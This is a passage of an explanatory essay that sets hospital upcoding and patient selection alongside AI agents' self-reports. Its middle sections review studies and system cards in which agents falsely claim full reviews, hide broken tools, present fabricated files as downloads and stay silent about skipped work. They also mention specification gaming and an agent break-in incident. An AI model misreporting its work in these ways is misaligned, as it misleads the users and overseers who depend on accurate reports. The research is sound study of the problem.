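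The share of their stays with such a complication rose by about 0.06 percentage points relative to the other hospitals. The average for all hospitals in the study was 0.26 percent, so the increase was between 16 and 34 percent of that average, depending on the quarter. It began one quarter before the penalty. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the software made records more complete in both directions, and that after 2007 the cost of coding explained more of hospitals' behavior than upcoding did.

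This is good evidence against the most cynical view of electronic records, but the disclosures cost hospitals less than it first appears. Medicare also withheld the extra payment if a hospital left the field blank or marked the documentation as insufficient. The researchers attribute the additional reports to hospitals filling in this field more completely, and a hospital that replaced a blank with a disclosure lost no further payment on that claim. The disclosure is still some evidence of honesty, because the hospital could have entered "present on arrival" and been paid. The researchers also note that hiding such complications could have cost a hospital more later, through audits and damage to its reputation.

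The conclusion that stricter enforcement would save little is harder to accept, because average upcoding across hundreds of conditions can be low even when hospitals widely abuse one diagnosis. The Inspector General's later audit found such abuse in claims for severe malnutrition.

### A legitimate code that hospitals were slow to use

If honest coding takes work, hospitals should sometimes fail to claim money they are entitled to. Sacarny (2018) found a large example in *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*. After the 2007 reform, a vague diagnosis of heart failure, listed as a complication, no longer raised the payment, but one that named the type of heart failure could. Doctors often had this information already and only had to write it down.

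Sacarny calculated that hospitals could have raised their Medicare revenue by more than 2 percent by always naming the type, but they captured only about half of this, which is a lot to give up in an industry with thin margins. This was partly because the hospital receives the money but the doctor writes the record. Many doctors work at more than one hospital, so Sacarny could compare how the same doctor documented at each. About four-fifths of the variation in adoption came from differences in hospitals' ability to get the details from their doctors.

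Hospitals that adopted the specific codes faster also tended to have better survival rates after heart attacks. This suggests that fast adoption was often a sign of good management, though it doesn't prove that each code was accurate. When a well-paid code keeps spreading for years after the price changed, as the heart failure codes in Crespin's data did, some of the late growth may therefore come from hospitals that were slow to learn how to claim what they were owed, rather than from upcoding.

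### The 2026 dispute over AI coding tools

With AI tools, hospitals no longer have to persuade busy doctors to write more. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, and coding software searches the chart for diagnoses that the hospital could bill. Private insurers say this leads to billing for complexity that isn't there, and during 2026 they published two sets of figures to support their claim.

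The first came in March from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, studied the company's privately insured hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of stays with a complication rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, while at the others it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. Choosing hospitals for their fast growth guarantees some of this difference, but the fast growers also started below the others and ended above them.

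Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. If more women were really losing dangerous amounts of blood, transfusions should have risen along with the diagnosis.

| Hospitals | Anemia diagnosis, 2022 | Anemia diagnosis, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
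| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The figures are shares of maternity stays in the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025. In the first group, the diagnosis tripled while transfusions, which started at a very low level, rose by half. A general increase in severe bleeding can't account for most of the rise in diagnoses.

But transfusions would also stay flat if the hospitals had always treated these women and had only now begun to record the diagnosis. Flat treatment rates are evidence that patients haven't become sicker, but they don't distinguish a false diagnosis from a true one that the hospital used to leave out. In 2022, the fast-growing hospitals reported anemia half as often as the others, which suggests that they had been leaving some diagnoses out.

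In 2025, at least 11.1 percent of maternity stays in the first group had the diagnosis but no transfusion, because only 1.2 percent had a transfusion. In 2022, that share was at most 4.0 percent. At least 7.1 points of the 8.3-point rise in diagnoses therefore involved women who had no transfusion. Transfusion claims can't show whether these women had mild anemia that doctors treated with iron or monitored with repeat blood tests, or had no anemia.

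One insurer audited the charts of maternity cases at a single hospital system, where the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. It found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for the condition. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that many diagnoses were unsupported, but it covers one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, and the auditor worked for the insurer, which pays the claims.

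In September the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, put the extra cost to its members at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Of this, $653 million came from secondary diagnoses (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses rose too, but transfusions again did not.

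Neither analysis establishes that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their coding grew, without data on which of them used AI. They link the growth to AI through timing, vendors' announcements and surveys, one of which found that nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI. For the September estimate, the association pointed out that coding grew as more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) notes that the release names no hospitals or vendors, and quotes the association's Luke Chalker as saying that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". Researchers could do a much better study, like the one on electronic records, if they knew when each hospital switched its tools on.

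The American Hospital Association replied that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools. It had made a fuller case in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before that estimate. The association argues that patients are older and have more chronic disease, and that hospitals are left with harder cases because simpler care has moved elsewhere. It also points out that staff still have to validate what the software suggests.

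These trends are real and could explain a good part of the slow rise at most hospitals. They don't explain well why one diagnosis tripled among women giving birth, who are not an aging group and still mostly deliver in hospitals. The association's main figure, a 5 percent rise in the average case weight between 2019 and 2024, is weak evidence too, because hospitals' own codes determine that average and it would rise in the same way if the insurers were right.

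Both sides have money at stake. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association partly owns Blue Health Intelligence, according to BenefitsPRO (2026), and its member insurers save money when they reject a code. The American Hospital Association represents hospitals, which gain when insurers accept the code. It accuses insurers of using software to cut payments without reading the chart, and of reporting their own members as sicker when Medicare pays them by risk score.

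They agree more in the details than their headlines suggest. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association told reporters there "may be an element of correct coding", though she thought upcoding was more likely. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had missed, and that others make no difference to the patient's care. It is unclear how many fall into each group. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. It also says that some tools may not keep the recording or transcript, in which case nobody can compare the note with what the patient said.

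### Cutting the rate for everyone

After the 2007 reform, Medicare used across-the-board rate cuts to offset the growth in coding. CMS expected hospitals to document more under the new severity levels, so it planned advance cuts totaling 4.8 percent over three years. Congress limited the first two cuts to 0.6 percent for 2008 and 0.9 percent for 2009, and required CMS to correct any shortfall later.

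To measure the effect, CMS ran the 2008 claims through both the old and new versions of the GROUPER. If patients had become sicker, the average weight should have risen under both. The average was 2.8 percent higher under the new version than under the old. For 2007 claims, which hospitals had coded before the new categories applied, the difference was only 0.3 percent. CMS attributed the remaining 2.5 percent to documentation and coding, and by 2009 its estimate had grown to 5.4 percent.

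The corrections took a decade:

- In 2011 and 2012, CMS applied a temporary cut of 2.9 percent each year to recover what it had overpaid in 2008 and 2009.
- It lowered the rate permanently by 2.0 percent in 2012 and 1.9 percent in 2013, which together with the first two cuts made up the 5.4 percent.
- The American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 ordered it to recover another $11 billion, because the permanent cuts had come late. CMS took a further 0.8 percent in each of 2014, 2015 and 2016, and 1.5 percent in 2017.
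- From 2018 to 2023 it gave most of that last group of cuts back in small steps.

CMS said it saw nothing wrong with hospitals taking full advantage of coding opportunities that the medical record supported, and it did not accuse them of fraud. It wanted to keep a change in categories from raising total spending, and an accurate new code can raise spending as much as a false one.

The difference is large for an individual hospital. Suppose half of all hospitals raise their reported weights by 8 percent while the other half, with equally sick patients, report as before. The average rises by 4 percent, and the payer divides its rate by 1.04 to compensate. The first half still gains 3.8 percent, and the second half loses 3.8 percent. A hospital that had always coded completely loses as much as one that never tried to. The cut doesn't discourage upcoding either, because one hospital's codes hardly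 move the national average, and the hospital is still paid almost as much as before for each complication it adds.

### What an AI agent reports against itself

The four cases have close equivalents in an AI agent's final report. An agent that fixed a bug might say that it ran the full set of tests when it ran none. It might list twenty passing tests that have nothing to do with the bug. It might start reporting checks that it has always run, perhaps because the developer asked for more detail. Or it might misread an error message and report a success in good faith. The first statement is an overclaim. So is the last if the work record shows that the agent did not do what it reported, because the definition does not depend on intent.

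A developer who sees reports becoming longer and more favorable therefore has the same problem as the insurers, because the change could come from false claims or from fuller reporting. Marking down every long report would work like Medicare's across-the-board cut, penalizing agents that did the work they described as much as agents that did not.

The test from the hospital complications is more useful here. If an agent's reports have become more complete, they should also include more of what counts against it, such as skipped files, failed tests and guesses it could not confirm. Suppose the work records for a hundred tasks contain 400 completed checks and 100 failed or skipped ones. The old reports include half of each. If the new reports include 360 of the completed checks and 90 of the others, they are fuller. If they include 360 of the completed checks but only 20 of the others, the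 agent has become selective, even if every sentence in the reports is true.

This works only if the agent loses something by disclosing, and a disclosure is most informative when silence would have earned the agent a better score. A hospital lost little by admitting a complication when a blank entry would have forfeited the payment anyway, and an agent likewise loses little by admitting a failure that the grader would have found. If training rewards any admission, the agent may learn to confess to trivial faults while hiding serious ones.

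## AI agents that report work they did not do

Most user complaints about AI agents do not concern overclaims, which are reports of work that the work record shows the agent did not do. In the earlier example, an agent that has to review forty files for security flaws opens only twenty-five. It would be overclaiming if it reported that it had reviewed all forty.

| What the agent writes | Overclaim? | Why |
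|---|---|---|
| It reviewed all forty files | Yes | The work record lists twenty-five |
| It reviewed twenty-five files and found nothing, though one has a flaw | No | The answer is wrong, but the account of the work is accurate |
| The login library has a well-known security hole, though it has none | No | This is an invented fact about the world, which the work record can't settle |
| A list of flaws, with nothing about how many files it opened | No | The agent is silent about the gap but has claimed nothing false |

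The table leaves out lies, because a lie depends on what the speaker knows. An agent that reports it finished all forty files may know that fifteen remain, or it may have lost track. It has overclaimed either way, but it has lied only if it knew.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition. To establish intent, a researcher would have to know what the model had worked out about its own progress, and the model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. Establishing that a claim is false is much easier because it requires only the work record. Likewise, an auditor can reject an unsupported diagnosis without proving that the hospital committed fraud. A user who relies on a false report is just as misinformed whether or not the model intended to deceive.

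### Reviews that the agent could have finished

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of tests in which an agent can finish every task. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure (100 files), a decision on whether payments software is ready for release (221 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from 519 documents in a software team's backlog. Even the largest set of files fills only 76 percent of the smallest context window (the text a model can hold at once) among the eight proprietary models. Smyth and colleagues did not pressure the agent to cut corners in their prompts, and they asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

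The researchers ran those eight models in their makers' own command-line tools and ran four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task twenty times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file of the task, whether by opening the file, by searching, or through a subagent (a second agent that it had given part of the work). Seeing the file's name in a list was not enough. This rule is lenient. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, and the researchers counted its review as complete although it had seen only 57 percent of the lines.

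A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted the gap or not mentioned it. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap.

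Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). Of the reports from those runs, 409 (52.8 percent) falsely claimed a complete review, 213 (27.5 percent) did not mention the gap, and 152 (19.6 percent) admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews. Across all 1,140 runs, 35.9 percent of reports falsely claimed a complete review and 54.6 percent were misleading in either way.

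The overclaims varied in size. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never looked inside 85 of them. In another run, however, Opus 5 gave the number of proofs it had read line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

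The models differed in how they misled. The table shows four of them, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim of a full review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |

Grok-4.6 overclaimed less than any other model, in 9.8 percent of its incomplete reviews, but in another 65.9 percent it did not mention that the review was incomplete. A buyer who compared models only on overclaims would choose Grok-4.6, even though Opus 5 misled least often when silence is also counted, in 59.0 percent of its incomplete reviews. GPT-5.6-luna misled most often, in 96.2 percent.

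### Whether the unread files mattered

A false claim of a full review would do little harm if the agent skipped only files that contained nothing of interest. To test whether this was the case, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. One defect was a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off. Before the main runs, they confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they repaired it.

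Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2 percent), while agents that touched every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4 percent). The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, but most of the gap is due to whether agents had seen all the lines needed to identify a defect. They reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had seen all those lines and 1.8 percent of the time when they had not.

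Agents that admitted a gap still missed 76.8 percent of the defects, the worst rate of any group, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Their rate was high partly because many of these admissions came from the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. Because these agents admitted the gap, their users knew to keep looking, unlike users who were given a false claim.

An agent can also read a file without checking it. Researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for a sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described the step in its correct form, as if it had recalled the standard argument instead of following the one on the page. In those runs it also wrote that it had checked the proof line by line. A record of which files the agent opened can't show that such a claim is false, so the benchmark probably misses some false reports.

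Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more honestly when they can delegate reading to subagents. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they either required or forbade the use of subagents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Misleading reports still fell from 46 to about 30 percent of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete.

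Agents may have misled more often in the remaining cases because they did not know that a subagent had skipped something. As Smyth and colleagues point out, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An agent that does this can overclaim without intending to deceive.

These rates apply to demanding tasks, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

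### Tasks that no agent could finish

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave eleven models 200 tasks made impossible by a broken tool, a missing file or a file that did not contain the answer. The paper's term "upward deception" comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors.

Their definition uses a function Φ that equals 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it does not. It can judge a task with goal *g* either from the final report *R* or from the full record of what happened, τ. Upward deception occurs when

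Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

Under this definition, the report makes the task look successful but the record does not. Despite the word "deception", it doesn't require intent either. It is broader than overclaiming, because an agent can make a failed task look successful by leaving out the failure.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
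| The file does not contain the answer | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Did not report that the download had failed | 72.0% |
| The file does not exist online | Did not report that the download had failed | 60.7% |

When the reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 hid the failure in 27.5 percent of runs and Kimi-k2 in 97.5 percent. In the two download tasks, agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the one the user had asked for in 22.3 percent of runs when the tool was missing and 45.0 percent when the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if the agent gave any hint that the content was made up, even inside the file.

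A false report is easier to recognize when the agent's task is blocked. OverclaimBench first had to measure how much work the agent had done. But if the agent cannot open a file at all, an answer it presents as coming from that file must be false, and the error message in the work record shows that the agent was told about the problem. Laziness can't explain the false answer, because no amount of effort would have opened the file, so the test isolates how an agent reports a failure.

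It can't show whether an agent skips work it could have done, which OverclaimBench does test. Since every run ends in failure, the percentages don't measure how often users receive false reports in ordinary work, where agents often succeed.

### What users have noticed

Two studies of real use come closer to ordinary work, but both depend on someone noticing the problem. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misreported the state of its work in 22.6 percent of these episodes.

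The 22.6 percent figure is a share of episodes in which a developer objected, not of all sessions. The category is also broader than overclaiming. It includes agents that said they had uploaded something when they had not, but also agents that did build the feature they reported and wrongly believed it worked.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but it did not necessarily become more common, because objections of all kinds became less frequent over the same period. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents on the command line, the share rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant.

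In the other study, *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task badly. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. In 679 of these failures (10.3 percent), the agent reported an action it had not taken. One user found that an agent had not updated one of fifteen files, although it had reported doing so.

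Mittal and colleagues warn that the Reddit shares do not measure how common each failure is. They also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it. The participants thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will undercount the most serious overclaims, because users who believe a false report will not complain about it.

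Both studies show that people encounter false reports outside the laboratory. Neither can give a rate per task, and OverclaimBench's rate comes from tasks designed to be hard, so it is still unclear how often an ordinary final report is false.

### What developers find in their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Several 2026 cards include tests of whether the model reports its work honestly, and newer models generally do better on these tests.

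OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests of whether models report their work honestly. The first uses coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to produce dishonest reports, and counts false statements about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work supposedly still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In the second, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search but has no working search tool. Sol's rate of failing to disclose this was ten times Astra's. OpenAI ran both comparisons at the highest reasoning setting and without the standard instructions that discourage this behavior in its products. It warns that the rates on the coding tasks should not be expected to match those in real use.

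Anthropic asks its models to summarize a coding session that has failed tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), the summaries were dishonest 65.2 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5. The figures come from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

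*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) also describes a review of 886 real sessions from the model's everyday use inside the company, which identified six recurring kinds of failure. Among other things, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

An AI model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did. But the model was less honest under pressure, and it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false when the harm seemed low.

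Fable 5's rate of misreporting varied widely between tests. It wrote dishonest summaries 4.6 percent of the time in Anthropic's test, but in OverclaimBench it falsely claimed a full review in 73.6 percent of its incomplete runs. A likely reason is that in Anthropic's test the failures are easy to see and the model only has to describe them. In OverclaimBench, the agent has to notice at the end of a long job that it never opened some of the files.

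It is unclear how far the newest improvements reach. OverclaimBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, was not encouraged that several specific kinds of misbehavior had dropped from high rates to almost zero in Astra. A developer can train away the failures it knows how to test for and leave similar ones in place. OpenAI says that, after training had finished, it built two of its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions. This guards against the problem, but OpenAI does not say the same when describing its two tests of honest reporting.

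### Proposed causes

Most explanations of overclaiming begin with training, and Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce it. In the first, already described, the grader relies on the final report, and a false claim scores higher than an honest admission. Researchers call this specification gaming because the model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

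In the second case, the grader never rewards a false report. The training tasks are short enough that the agent always does the work it describes, so training can't distinguish a model that has learned to finish its work from one that has learned to write that it has finished. The two behave identically until a task becomes long and tedious. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

If the first explanation is right, a developer's training logs should contain many overclaims that earned a high reward, and if the second is right, almost none. Anthropic already screens training episodes for cheating and related behavior, so a developer could check this.

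Guo and colleagues suggest two further causes. Training may push models harder to give complete, helpful-looking answers than to admit gaps. Tool errors also reach the agent as brief messages without instructions, so the agent may treat them as minor glitches and carry on. They tested neither idea directly. Tang and colleagues suggest, also without testing it, that rewards favor working code because honest reporting is harder to measure.

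Guo and colleagues tested how the user's instructions affect whether agents hide a failure. When they stopped requiring three of their models to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, the share of runs that hid the failure fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95.0 to 72.5 percent for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. Part of this drop may be trivial, since an agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D cannot mention that the file would not open. But all three models still hid about half or more of the failures when they could write freely.

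Removing the follow-up task after a failed download helped by 2.5 to 20 points. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem helped more, by 33 to 48 points, but they still hid the failure in 25 to 50 percent of runs. The wording of a request can therefore affect how often a model makes false reports, but it doesn't explain why the model makes them.

After OpenAI blamed its graders for o3's false claims, it trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. It reports that this reduced the problem. This is the nearest thing to a test of the reward explanation, and it is some evidence that rewards can change how a model reports its work. It doesn't prove that rewards caused the original problem, since training can also suppress behavior that arose for another reason.

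The benefit of training against deception also seems to have been narrow. When Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5, which had received such training, it always reported that a requested file did not exist online, but it hid the lack of a download tool in 72.5 percent of runs. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Rewarding an agent for admitting that a task is impossible may do little to teach it to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

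Researchers could run an experiment on agents comparable to Dafny's study of the 1988 price change. They would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, grade one copy on its final reports and the other against its work records, and compare how often each overstates its work. Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues ran such an experiment.

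## Choosing easy patients and easy tasks

A hospital practices case selection when it seeks out the cheaper patients within a category and avoids the costlier ones. Auditors can't detect this by looking for unsupported codes, because every claim can be accurate. Medicare bases its price on the average cost of all patients in the category, so a hospital that treats only the healthier half collects a price set for a sicker mix of patients. Its patients will probably also go home sooner and die less often, which looks like good care.

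Dafny found that hospitals did not admit many more people with the better-paid diagnoses after 1988. Hospitals could still have been selecting easier patients, because a hospital can admit the same number of pneumonia patients as before and favor the healthier ones.

### Creaming, skimping and dumping

Suppose the payer fixes a price *P* for everyone in a category. The provider can see that one patient has diabetes and a weak heart while another is otherwise healthy, so it can predict what usual care will cost for each of them, *c*. The payer knows only the average. The health economist Randall Ellis distinguished three strategies that a provider in this position might use:

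- Creaming is giving easy patients more service than they need, in order to attract more of them.
- Skimping is giving hard patients less service than they need.
- Dumping is avoiding hard patients altogether.

All three follow from the difference between *P* and *c*. Let *x* be what a hospital spends on each patient beyond the cost of usual care, with a negative *x* meaning a cut, and let *n* be the number of patients who come. Its profit from patients with the same *c* is

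profit = *n*(*P* − *c* − *x*)

In this invented example, ten such patients come each year if the hospital provides usual care. Every extra $50 of service per patient attracts one more, and every $50 cut drives one away, so *n* = 10 + *x*/50. Profit is highest at *x* = (*P* − *c* − 500)/2, as long as any patients still come. With *P* at $7,000, the hospital's most profitable choices are as follows.

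| Cost of usual care | Profit from usual care | Most profitable change | Patients | New profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $15,000 | Spend $500 more on each | 20 | $20,000 |
| $7,000 | $0 | Spend $250 less on each | 5 | $1,250 |
| $8,500 | −$15,000 | Treat none | 0 | $0 |

The rows show creaming, skimping and dumping, in that order. Skimping helps the hospital both by lowering the cost of each patient and by encouraging some of them to go elsewhere. At $8,500, all the patients would leave before the hospital had cut enough to cover its loss, so it is better off without them. It can avoid them without turning anyone away, by not having an emergency department or not employing the specialists they need.

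If the payer instead repaid each patient's costs plus a small margin, all three groups would be equally profitable. The fixed price makes some patients more profitable than others. The example ignores doctors' concern for their patients, which should weaken all three strategies.

### Separating changed treatment from changed patients

Since no single claim is wrong, a payer has to look for selection in a hospital's patients as a group. It can check whether they are less sick than other hospitals' patients in the same payment category. It can also estimate what they would cost at an average hospital and compare that with what it pays. Both methods require data on differences in severity that the price doesn't already account for. Following individual patients can help when such data are poor, especially if the payer can find out whom a hospital refused or transferred.

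Without such a method, the effects of a new payment system are easy to misread. If the average hospital stay becomes shorter, hospitals may be treating the same patients less or treating easier patients. Patients may also have moved to hospitals that always had shorter stays.

Ellis and McGuire (1996), in *Hospital response to prospective payment*, separated these effects. In January 1989, New Hampshire's Medicaid program stopped reimbursing hospitals for their psychiatric care costs and began paying a fixed sum per stay. The study covers adults under 65 whom Medicaid classed as mentally disabled. Many had repeated hospital stays, so Ellis and McGuire could compare the same person's stays before and after the change. If a person's stays at the same hospital became shorter, the hospital had probably changed its treatment, since the patient was the same.

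At three hospitals with secure units for the most severely ill, the same patient's stay fell by about 6.5 days. The average stay there fell by only 3.8 days, from 18.6 to 14.8. Ellis and McGuire attribute the 2.7-day difference to sicker patients, whose longer stays partly offset the change in treatment. They found no clear change in treatment at the other private hospitals.

Across all hospitals, the average stay fell by 4.5 days:

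| Cause | Change in average stay |
|---|---|
| Less treatment for the same patients | −1.8 days |
| A sicker mix of patients | +0.3 days |
| Patients moving to hospitals with shorter stays | −3.0 days |

Two-thirds of the fall therefore came from patients changing hospitals. Before the reform, the state psychiatric hospital, where people stayed much longer, took about two-thirds of admissions. By the end of the study, it took about one-third.

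New Hampshire set its fixed prices generously so that private hospitals would take sicker patients, and they did, because even a fairly sick patient is profitable when *P* is high enough. A secure unit received about $7,000 for a patient with schizophrenia, while a hospital that treated such patients in ordinary beds received about $2,200.

The study also found signs of creaming (competing for cheap patients) and skimping (cutting back on care for expensive ones). Short stays became longer and long stays became shorter. A fixed price could also produce much the same pattern by leading staff to treat everyone for a standard length of time.

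The raw data showed stays falling by 10.3 days, but much of that came from new management at the state hospital, so Ellis and McGuire left out the first six months. Their decomposition also assumes that each person's illness stayed about equally severe, and the average patient had only 2.9 admissions from which to judge this. The payment change is a fairly convincing cause of the shorter stays, since stays for psychiatric patients outside Medicaid did not shorten.

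### Hospitals owned by their doctors

Doctors who own part of a hospital are unusually well placed to select patients. They can often choose whether to admit a patient there or to a nearby general hospital, and they know the patient's other illnesses before deciding. US law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest, but it exempts ownership of a whole hospital. The exemption made sense for large general hospitals, where one doctor's referrals hardly affect profits. By the early 2000s, however, doctors were investing in small hospitals that specialized in heart care, joint care or surgery.

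GAO's *Specialty Hospitals* (2003) counted 92 specialty hospitals in February of that year, three times as many as in 1990. About 70 percent of those open or under development had doctors among their owners. Of the 25 hospitals for which GAO had data on all patients, 21 treated a smaller share of severely ill patients than general hospitals in the same area did for the same diagnoses. At one heart hospital in Arizona, 17 percent of patients with the most common diagnoses were severely ill, compared with 22 percent at 26 general hospitals nearby. GAO did not work out how much money such a difference was worth.

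MedPAC's *Physician-Owned Specialty Hospitals* (2005), a report that Congress had requested, used 2002 data on 48 hospitals and began with national figures for how well Medicare paid for each type of patient. For one kind of heart bypass surgery, the ratio of payment to cost was 47 percent above the Medicare average for the least ill patients and 21 percent below it for the sickest. For heart failure, it ranged from 50 percent above the average to 51 percent below.

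MedPAC then calculated how profitable each hospital would be if it had average costs and differed from other hospitals only in its patients. A value of 1.09 means the hospital's patients should be 9 percent more profitable than average. For comparison, MedPAC did the same for specialized hospitals that doctors did not own.

| Hospitals | Effect of which DRGs they treat | Effect of severity within DRGs | Combined |
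|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, doctor-owned | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Heart, other owners | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Orthopedic, doctor-owned | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Orthopedic, other owners | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Surgical, doctor-owned | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Surgical, other owners | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

General hospitals in the same markets had combined values of about 1.01. Only the severity column measures case selection. Doctor-owned hospitals had the healthier patients in all three specialties, so specialization alone doesn't explain the difference. The surgical figures are the least reliable, because those 11 hospitals treated only 1,117 Medicare patients that year.

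These figures are expected profits, which the hospitals did not necessarily earn. Their patients went home 17 to 31 percent sooner than expected, but their costs per patient were no lower than at other hospitals and may have been higher. GAO's second report, also called *Specialty Hospitals* (2003), found that specialty hospitals did about as well financially as general hospitals on Medicare inpatients, and better across all payers and services.

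The doctors' main defense was that sending complicated patients elsewhere is good medicine, because a small surgical hospital may have no kidney specialist to call if something goes wrong. Some of the hospitals had written policies against admitting anyone who needed a ventilator or critical care, and some surgeons told MedPAC openly that they sent patients with lung or heart disease to the general hospital. These referrals have a good medical reason, but Medicare still pays the specialty hospital as if it had an average mix of patients, and it pays the general hospital no more for taking the difficult ones.

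Hospitals also shape their mix of patients through the services they offer. An emergency department brings in patients the hospital didn't choose. GAO's second report found that 45 percent of specialty hospitals had emergency departments, compared with 92 percent of general hospitals.

Transfers revealed much less. The typical doctor-owned heart hospital transferred out only 45 of its roughly 2,000 patients a year and received more than 500 from other hospitals. If most selection happens in the doctor's office, before admission, a payer that tracks only transfers will miss it.

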